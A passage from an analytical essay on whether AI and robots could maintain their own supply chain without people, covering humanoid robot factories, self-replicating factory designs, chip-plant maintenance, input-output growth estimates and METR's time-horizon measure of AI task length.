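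UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, China, on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant's humanoids unstack, stack, load and carry goods alongside human staff. These are warehouse jobs. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, traces the announcement to the company's WeChat post and reports that robots "assist" with manufacturing, testing and storage. The planned output of 10,000 robots does not require a factory that runs without people. At one robot every ten minutes, it would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, which is fewer than the number of working days in a year.

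The carmaker XPeng started a production line for its IRON humanoid in Guangzhou in 2026. XPeng says machines do more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes, in an industry that has relied on labour-intensive, semi-manual assembly, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). Because that figure counts processes rather than working hours, the manual processes could still account for most of the labour if they include the cabling and the hands. Humanoid Guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* points out that one finished robot does not demonstrate volume output. XPeng had planned to start mass production by the end of the year (XPENG, 2026), but by late November the planned start was January 2027, according to Faisal's *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (2026).

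Figure promised in 2025 that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year by assembling key components and carrying parts between stations. Its April 2026 update lists internal research, data collection, housework and commercial projects as uses for the finished robots, but not work on the production line. Some robots may still work there, but a company that had kept such a promise would normally mention it.

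Figure's descriptions of its robots at work also warrant caution. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations" at a BMW plant. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a Figure robot had operated there only outside production hours, practising picking up and placing parts. Later a single robot did the same task during live production.

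None of these four companies has a documented period in which its humanoid factory ran with nobody there.

### Closure, from von Neumann to the Moon

A factory that ran for years without people on the floor would still depend on people elsewhere for every part it could not make. The share of its own parts that a factory can make, called its closure, is therefore separate from how long it can run unattended.

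The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary describe the version closest to engineering, which he only sketched informally. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, and if not, throws it back and tries another. Once it has joined all the parts, it copies its tape into the new machine, which could not build anything without it, and switches the new machine on.

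Von Neumann's sketch covers assembly and assumes an unlimited supply of parts. Konrad Zuse, who built the first programmable digital computer, wanted machines to make the parts too. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he imagined a tool factory that could reproduce its own essential components, and recalled that the idea met "complete opposition". The book also cites researcher Barry McMullin's warning that a machine that can build a very wide range of machines cannot necessarily build itself.

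NASA studied the question for ten weeks in the summer of 1980. Its administrator, Robert Frosch, had said the year before that the technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders wanted to avoid the subject as too controversial, but Frosch insisted, and four members broke away and formed their own team. They designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon. Robots would mine the soil and pave the ground, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other sections would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory would produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself. The team called its numbers crude estimates, and NASA's next leadership did not fund the project.

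The team proposed three stages. First, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and more arms from ready-made modules, such as circuit boards and limb sections. Next, it would build them from smaller components, such as chips, motors and bearings. Finally, the arms would build the machines that make those components. The factories of 2026 build far more complicated robots than the first stage called for, but people still do the final assembly in Munich, so even the first stage is incomplete there.

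*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter that came out of this work, divides closure into matter, energy and information. A factory needs to make its own parts, power its work and control it. If people on Earth steered the lunar robots, the factory would lack closure of information even if it made every part. Progress in AI since 1980 bears mostly on information and much less on matter. The chapter sets three tests for parts: whether the factory can make every kind, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. If a factory needs 100 bearings a day but makes only ten, it passes only the first test.

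Filling a gap can also open new ones. To make its own bearings, a factory needs a grinding machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose the factory starts with *N* kinds of part, and each kind adds on average *r* new kinds to the list because of the machines that make it. The new kinds add more in turn, so the total is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N ÷ (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, it ends at 2,000 when *r* is 0.5 and at 10,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. Closure depends on machines that can each make many kinds of part, such as lathes, because they keep *r* low.

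Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", because the factory would need them in small amounts and could not make them. Their examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but need extreme accuracy or purity. The balls in a good bearing differ by no more than a thousandth of a millimetre, and a factory can only check a sensor against something more accurate. Chips are the hardest to make, because chip plants are far larger and more complicated than any robot factory.

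The lunar team also calculated how much raw material it would take to supply the last few percent. In all three of its material lists, 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil contained more than 90% of what one kilogram of machinery needed. Supplying 100% took 45 kilograms of soil for a design with 18 chemical elements, 1,631 kilograms for one with 28, and 2,984 kilograms for one with 84. The rare elements cause the difference. Ores on Earth are richer, so the exact figures don't apply here, but the advice to design machines around a small number of common elements still does. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it covers only whether the right elements are present, not whether they can be made into a chip.

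### A factory that makes 90% of its robot

A made-up bill of materials for a 60-kilogram humanoid shows what such percentages hide.

| Parts | Mass | Number of parts | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, housings and covers | 25 kg | 300 | Own factory |
| Motors | 12 kg | 600 | Own factory |
| Gearboxes, without bearings | 9 kg | 500 | Own factory |
| Battery pack | 8 kg | 200 | Own factory |
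| Bearings | 3 kg | 150 | Suppliers |
| Cables and connectors | 2 kg | 350 | Suppliers |
| Sensors and cameras | 0.6 kg | 100 | Suppliers |
| Chips and other electronics | 0.4 kg | 800 | Suppliers |

The factory makes 54 of the 60 kilograms, so its closure is 90% by mass. By number of parts it is only 53%. If deliveries stop, neither figure tells the owner how many more robots the factory can build. That depends on whichever part runs out first:

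robots left = the smallest value of (stock of a part ÷ number needed per robot)

With 2,000 sets of electronics in stock and plenty of everything else, the factory can build 2,000 more robots. At one robot an hour, around the clock, it runs out of electronics after 83 days and production stops completely, even though it still has the other parts.

Vitamin parts, which the factory cannot make itself, weigh little and are easy to stockpile. A stockpile could support maintenance for a long time, but growth would soon exhaust it. If the factory stopped selling robots and only maintained its own workforce of 1,000, and one robot in ten needed new electronics each year, a stock of 2,000 sets would weigh 800 kilograms and last 20 years. This may be feasible because chips keep well in dry storage, although the factory's machine tools need electronics too and bearings would probably wear out faster.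 But if the workforce doubled every year, it would need 1,000 new sets in the first year and 2,000 in the second, so the same stock would run out after 18 months.

### A machine shop that copies itself

Carl Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a machine, called an Autofac, that would copy itself using some parts made elsewhere. It would be a metal shed about one metre cubed, weighing 50 kilograms. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall and a miniature machine shop, with a mill, a lathe, a grinder, an oven, and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI model in a distant data centre would control it, using ordinary software for planning and for steering the tools, and would ask a person for help when it got stuck. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac would build a second shed.

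Feynman estimates the copying time from human work. A machinist would need about a year to build a machine shop, a figure that a professional machinist found plausible. Tools at one-fifth of normal size finish each movement five times sooner, a machine that never rests gets through four times as many hours, and a clumsy robot takes twice as long as a person:

52 weeks × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 ≈ 5 weeks

Doubling every five weeks would turn one shed into about a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. The estimate is very sensitive to how long the robot takes compared with a person, and the factor of two used here is a guess. Meta's cabling robots were slower than technicians, and machining involves many more kinds of task. If the robot takes 20 times as long as a person, each copy takes a year, and there would be only eight sheds after three years.

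Feynman estimates that an Autofac needs, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. He took these proportions from the American economy as a whole. Once the sheds had built their own steel mill and windmills, people would only have to supply a "starter pack" of about one kilogram per shed, containing the electronics, copper wire, abrasives and other non-steel parts. One commenter objected that steel is easy to work and most of the effort goes into the starter pack, so the value of the parts, or the number of people who make them, would be a better measure than weight. Another noted that America imports many of its chips from Taiwan, so its own consumption of materials understates what it depends on.

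These objections seem right, but they do not show that the machine is impossible. The first commenter thought that an Autofac with bought-in electronics was already feasible, and that one under remote human control had been feasible for decades. But he thought it could not compete with ordinary factories. He suggested starting with part of the problem, such as a machine that can assemble a copy of itself but not make the parts. Feynman expects a large project and many years of work.

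Feynman also concedes the most general objection, that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. Taken literally, this is too strong. As another commenter pointed out, the economy could reproduce itself without pianos or most of its thousand types of car, and an economy without people would not need food or housing either. The lunar team concluded that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The only example known to work is the whole economy, which includes people.

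Simplification helps least with the starter pack, the electronics, wire and abrasives that come from factories outside the system. An Autofac can manage with four sizes of screw, but it still needs chips, and making chips takes a large industry even if the factory using them is only a small shed. A billion Autofacs would need a billion starter packs, which would weigh about a million tonnes.

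## The supply chain of chips, power equipment and materials behind both

A data centre depends on outside suppliers even more than a robot factory does, because it makes none of its own parts. Keeping 100,000 GPUs running for ten years without upgrading them would take about 70,000 replacements if 7% fail permanently each year, as the Llama 3 figures suggest. At 150 megawatts, the site would also use about 13 terawatt-hours of electricity over the same ten years. A robot factory that kept up Figure's rate of one humanoid an hour would build 87,600 robots in that time, containing about 2.3 million actuators. Most actuator motors contain rare-earth magnets.

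The table lists the industries that make these goods. They don't publish comparable figures on automation, so the last column is a rough judgement.

| Supply | Who makes it | How automated the work is |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones | Highly, except for upkeep and problem-solving |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the fast memory for AI chips | Much like AI chips |
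| Optical transceivers | Many assemblers, fewer makers of lasers | Partly; people do much of the assembly and testing |
| Transformers | Many firms; China makes about half by volume | Little for large ones, whose coils people wind and insulate |
| Gas turbines | Three firms make most of the large ones | Machining mostly; assembly and overhaul much less |
| Coolant | Many chemical firms | Highly; small crews run continuous processes |
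| Motors | Many firms, a large share of them in China | Highly for standard sizes, less for unusual ones |
| Rare-earth magnets | China makes about nine-tenths | Partly; furnaces and presses need people to tend them |

An operator could buy some of this in advance. An eight-GPU server costs about $275,000, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) by the researcher Damon Binder. At that price, 70,000 spare GPUs, bought in whole servers, would cost $2.4 billion, a little under half of what the original site cost to build and equip. So a rich operator could do without a chip plant for ten years, but not indefinitely, and not if the site had to grow.

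Power equipment is harder to stockpile. A transformer can last for decades, so a site might never need a new one, but if one fails and there is no spare, the wait is 128 to 144 weeks, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, an unsigned website. A gas turbine needs new parts in its hot section after roughly three years of continuous running. Using grid power instead shifts that work to people elsewhere. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030. They share power stations and lines with everyone else, so nobody could keep just their part of the grid running.

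Binder estimates that semiconductors make up about 49% of the capital in an AI data centre, electrical equipment 10%, and construction and machinery 7% each. Chip plants are also the hardest part of the supply chain to copy.

### Inside a chip plant

A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon (wafers) one layer at a time. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away whatever the film leaves uncovered and deposit new material. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months, and people hardly ever touch it. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software assigns each box's destination.

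Software also handles a growing share of the planning, control and diagnosis in chip factories. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that it uses AI for dispatching, tuning and diagnosing equipment, process control, maintenance and quality inspection, which lets engineers concentrate on solving problems. *TSMC uses Nvidia AI to boost chip factory efficiency* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company also uses it for scheduling and for the intensive calculations behind lithography, the step that projects the pattern. TSMC is also exploring a virtual factory for testing layouts before it moves machines. A single TSMC plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, and engineers in Taiwan can control the company's American plant remotely, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*.

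Most of the remaining manual work in chip factories is maintaining the machines. A Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, says that at Samsung, machines move the wafers while people maintain the equipment, supply parts and manage the building. In an etching machine, for example, the plasma that carves the wafer also eats away at the rings around it. Somebody has to open the vacuum chamber, swap the worn rings, align the new ones, close the chamber and run test wafers before production can resume. When a machine breaks or its output drifts for no obvious reason, the job is less predictable, and the machine's manufacturer often sends its own field engineers.

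A robot already does some of the routine maintenance on etching machines. Lam Research, which makes them, introduced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base, in December 2024. It has interchangeable tools for three maintenance tasks and installs consumable parts more than twice as accurately as a person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. That accuracy matters because a slightly misplaced ring can spoil wafers. But a human operator controls Dextro, according to Price (2024) in *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*, and at launch it worked on only two series of Lam's etching machines, though Oitzman reported plans for more.

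Inspection is further along, as it is in data centres. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots patrolling the level beneath its Singapore plant, which houses pumps and other support equipment. According to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), they have covered about 900 kilometres and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a 99% mission success rate. Spot reads gauges and takes temperatures, which can reveal an overheating pump early (최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*). A GlobalFoundries employee told Boston Dynamics that fitting sensors to every piece of equipment in such a large plant would not be economical. In early 2027 GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, to see which manual jobs it could do and whether it can move safely among the pipes.

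Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate maintenance in its chip plants. It plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. The first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly also working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs (Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). Rivals rarely cooperate like this, so the three companies seem serious about unmanned plants. But they still have to agree on chargers, so they are some way from running plants without people.

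To estimate how reliable the robots would have to be, suppose a plant has 3,000 machines and each needs hands-on work once a month, which is a guess. That is 3,000 jobs a month, or 100 a day. If robots failed on 1% of them, people would have to step in 30 times a month. Reducing that to once a month would mean cutting the failure rate thirtyfold, which is nearly five halvings. Even 1% is optimistic, because Spot's 99% figure is for patrols, where a robot can repeat a missed gauge reading. A robot that scratches a chamber during maintenance can't undo the damage.

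### The few firms that make the machines

A fab that could maintain its own machines would still need spare parts. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. ASML depends on Zeiss for optics, and Zeiss depends on Schott for special glass. Much of this work is done in a few places in southern Germany, where Trumpf also makes the lasers, according to *Chapter 22* of The Machine Behind AI. According to the same chapter, 70 to 90% of semiconductor-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Two mines there supply the quartz, and Hurricane Helene hit the town in September 2024.

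Having few suppliers means there are fewer factories to automate, but these suppliers build in small numbers. ASML ships a few dozen EUV machines a year, each with a huge number of parts, so its workers do many jobs only occasionally. A robot that learns from demonstrations would get little practice at these jobs, as it would with the main pumps of a data centre. The savings from automating such a job would also be small compared with the price of an EUV machine.

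dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the lithography monopolies and the know-how behind them tie AI to human workers in a way that nobody can design around. That is probably too strong. Older kinds of chip don't need EUV, and more companies can make the equipment for them. A machine economy could fall back on those chips for robots and power electronics, and run its AI on them too if it had enough electricity. It would get much less computing from each watt, and it would still need ordinary lithography machines, pure chemicals and clean rooms, all of which people now maintain.

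### If every chip worker vanished

In Lee's thought experiment, every chip worker vanishes, and restarting the fabs could take decades because the workers' unwritten knowledge is lost with them. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Lee expects that most routine fab tasks are already automated and that the remaining work depends on people with this kind of knowledge, such as the night-shift worker who knows how to fix a machine.

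Cotra replied to Lee that by then companies will have trained AI systems to do this work through reinforcement learning (rewarding the system when it succeeds), because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argued that AI systems may become good at learning things they were never trained on. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

In arguing from profit, Cotra partly rejects Lee's thought experiment, in which the workers vanish before anyone has captured what they know. She expects AI to learn alongside them for years. Lee doubted that the profit was so large, because replacing the workers would save some thousands of salaries but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs, since TSMC is not expanding quickly enough for the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more fabs would be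 profitable, but suspected that hard-to-transfer expertise limited how many could be built. If he is right, Cotra's point is stronger, because a company that could put the expertise into software could build plants wherever it liked.

Companies are collecting data. Samsung has built a platform that shares process data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, and it describes this as groundwork for an unmanned fab, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). But process data are mostly temperatures, pressures and wafer measurements, and don't include what a technician noticed on opening the chamber or why she tried one fix before another. The profit motive is also weaker further up the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, raised this problem for the many suppliers behind a chip, and Cotra said she expected general-purpose robots to cover them. Automating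 the obscure suppliers would therefore depend on AI that learns quickly.

Learning by trial also takes time that faster thinking can't save. If a wafer spends three months in the plant, ten full attempts made one after another take two and a half years. Engineers shorten this by testing a few steps separately and running many variants at once, and an AI system could do the same. It would still gain far more from needing a tenth as many trials than from thinking ten times as fast.

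Experiments could help distinguish between the two replies. To test whether training captures the know-how, a chipmaker could train a system on its service records up to a certain date, then check whether it diagnosed the next year's faults as well as the engineers did. To test whether a system can learn a process that was absent from its training, the chipmaker could give it manuals and test wafers for that process, count the weeks until the share of working chips reached a normal level, and compare the result with that of a team of engineers new to the process.

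The most informative test would be to send the experts on one production line home for a month or more and let AI direct unskilled helpers. If output held up, the remaining obstacle would be robot hands rather than knowledge. TSMC's remote control of its American plant isn't such a test, because experts still run it from Taiwan.

### Counting the people

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* lists a few of them: equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, cobalt miners in Kolwezi, migrants working at aluminium smelters in Yunnan, and clean-room technicians in Hsinchu. Cotra asked for a full mapping of the chain, which could replace her guess with a count, but nobody seems to have done it.

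Two studies cover parts of this supply chain and its workforce. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) maps about 400 sites from mines to data centres and scores the links by how fragile they are. It does not count workers, which would need much more data. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* models the skilled tradespeople that the American build-out of AI needs, and cites the electricians' union's aim of bringing more than 100,000 new electricians into the trade. That figure covers one trade in one country, and the study is more about construction than upkeep.

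A rough calculation suggests that Cotra's guess is the right order of magnitude or somewhat high. *The Machine Behind AI* puts spending on the AI build-out at $725 billion a year. All of that becomes somebody's wages or profits along the chain, so dividing it by the income an average worker generates gives a number of workers:

$725 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 24 million

$725 billion ÷ $150,000 ≈ 5 million

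$30,000 per worker is roughly the world average, and $150,000 is closer to the average in a rich country. Chip companies earn far more per worker than either, so the number of people paid this way could be below 5 million. But the calculation omits the people who run existing power stations and data centres, and everyone who feeds, houses and treats the workers. It also includes people who only build new capacity, and who aren't needed at first to keep existing machines running.

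### Binder's input-output estimate

A better count could use input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project US steel demand for 1950. His projection was correct to within a couple of percentage points. Binder (2026) uses them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* to ask how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work.

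Imagine an economy with a single product, machines, that also serve as materials. It makes $1 million worth a year. It uses up $450,000 of that as materials and energy and $50,000 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $500,000 for expansion. If it takes $900,000 of equipment to produce $1 million a year, the growth rate is

500,000 ÷ 900,000 ≈ 0.56 a year

and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.56, or about 15 months. Labour doesn't appear, because the machines supply it.

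The real calculation does this for 398 industries at once. Let *x* be the list of their outputs. The matrix *A* holds the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs. If the economy reinvests everything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Binder finds the mix of industries that satisfies this equation and the corresponding growth rate. John von Neumann, whose self-copying machine is described above, worked out the theory. This growth rate is an upper limit for an economy that keeps using the same production methods, here those of the United States in 2017.

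Binder then adds two industries to replace the workers. A $30,000 robot body that works almost without pause replaces about four full-time workers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can do the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more. Even if robots cost ten times as much and the work needs ten times as much computing, output doubles in just over two years with plants running their present hours.

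| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Plants run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plants never stop, costlier mining, construction delays | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, mining costs and delays, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

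These rates apply to an economy that already consists largely of machinery, metals and construction. Starting from today's economy, energy output would take about four years to double and another two to double again, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Of the important sectors, power is the slowest to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital.

Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, had already made the same calculation for an economy in which robots make robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if AI did no research. The arithmetic is therefore fairly well supported, given full automation. But because Binder assumes full automation, his result can only be used to estimate how fast a self-maintaining machine economy could grow once it existed, not when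 it will exist. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objected that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

Binder argues for the assumption separately. He thinks an AI system that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, and that hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control, but not that a robot can do it quickly enough or for months without breaking. Lee's doubts are mostly about durability and repair.

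Commenters on Binder's series said chips were the most likely bottleneck. One thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be tricky with current technology, and would depend on whether much higher spending could expand such a complex industry fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could build more capacity in advance to make up for long lead times. He added that he had not investigated this in detail, and that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck. The tables could miss such a bottleneck because they measure an industry by what people pay for its products. A cheap but irreplaceable lens or chemical barely shows up in them, even though production would stop without it, as with the robot factory's missing electronics.

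The evidence on construction speed is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC has been building or converting nine fab phases a year, up from an average of four, so money and demand can speed up expansion. But *Counting Atoms* estimates that a fab takes three to four years to build and bring to full output. Binder's delay for buildings averages six months.

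Raw materials look like less of an obstacle. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of equipment would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. In an economy ten times today's size, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne, though aluminium could replace much of the copper. Oil is a bigger problem, because a fourfold expansion would use up most of what is left, and switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years.

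Some jobs may resist automation, but Binder argues that people could do them. If one task in twenty still needs humans, workers freed from the other nineteen can take it over, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. This is a reasonable argument about growth when there are plenty of people, provided that they can learn the jobs and live near them, but it doesn't show that the supply chain could maintain itself without them. If the task that still needs humans is repairing lithography machines, a chain without people stops making advanced chips as soon as those machines fail.

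## How long a task AI can finish, and how reliably

Repairing a lithography machine or restarting a failed data hall starts with diagnosing the fault. Diagnosis needs no hands, and AI agents already do similar work in software. The best-known measure of how well they do it is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

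### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every answer.

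METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It paid skilled professionals to attempt them and used more than 800 of their attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.

Next, agents attempt each task several times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. METR then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, *t*:

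chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1 ÷ *p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For the 80% horizon, the bracket equals one quarter. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

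### What a time horizon is not

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and reseating a thousand transceivers is likewise a short task done a thousand times.

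It also doesn't mean that AI can do any job made up of tasks shorter than 40 hours. The people METR times know the subject but not the particular project, like a new employee. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take about two to eight hours for someone who knows the system well, as data-centre engineers usually do.

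Time horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, according to a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's software tasks. METR's figures are therefore relevant to diagnosis and planning in a data centre, but hardly relevant to physical repair.

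### From seven months per doubling to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but since 2023 it was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The old set of tasks gave 165 days for those later years, so the estimate depends on which tasks are used.

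| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The table uses the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 but the January figures for the other models. When METR added an early version of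 Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Cotra's forecasts show how fast the field was moving. In January 2026, her median guess was that AI would be able to finish 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old version. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is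 doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this horizon is at the top of Cotra's January range but well short of her March guess.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Getting there from 40 hours now requires about 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months, it would do so by early 2028.

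### Work that needs judgement

The November update also tested models on work that a computer can't easily score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gap partly to training. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

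Models are improving at this work too. A year ago, METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A competent design may still not be worth using, and the grades are too coarse to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Much of the repair work in a data centre suits AI better because the result is easy to check. For example, a repaired link either carries data or doesn't. Preventive work is harder to check. If an agent postpones a generator's oil change, nobody learns whether that was a mistake until the generator has to start. Deciding which broken machine gets the last spare part is similarly hard to check, and an unattended site would face that decision more often as its stocks ran down.

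### From 50% to 99%

A site that runs itself needs much better odds than one in two. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine *b*:

*b* = ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.81

The 99% horizon follows from the same curve:

137 minutes × (1 ÷ 99)^(1/0.81) ≈ half a minute

The task length GPT-5 can complete with 99% success, half a minute, is about eight doublings below the 137 minutes it can complete with 50% success. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months and the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape, GPT-5's successors would reach 99% success at a given task length almost two and a half years after reaching 50%.

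The same calculation gives strange results for newer models. The first Opus 4.6 row below uses METR's corrected figures. The second uses an experiment in which METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. There is no 80% figure for GPT-6 Astra, so its two rows assume values of *b* like those of the earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | *b* | Implied 99% horizon |
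|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 0.8 | Half a minute |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Just over 1 hour | 0.6 | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Opus 4.6, no failures under 15 minutes | 9 hours | Just over 2 hours | 0.9 | About 4 minutes |
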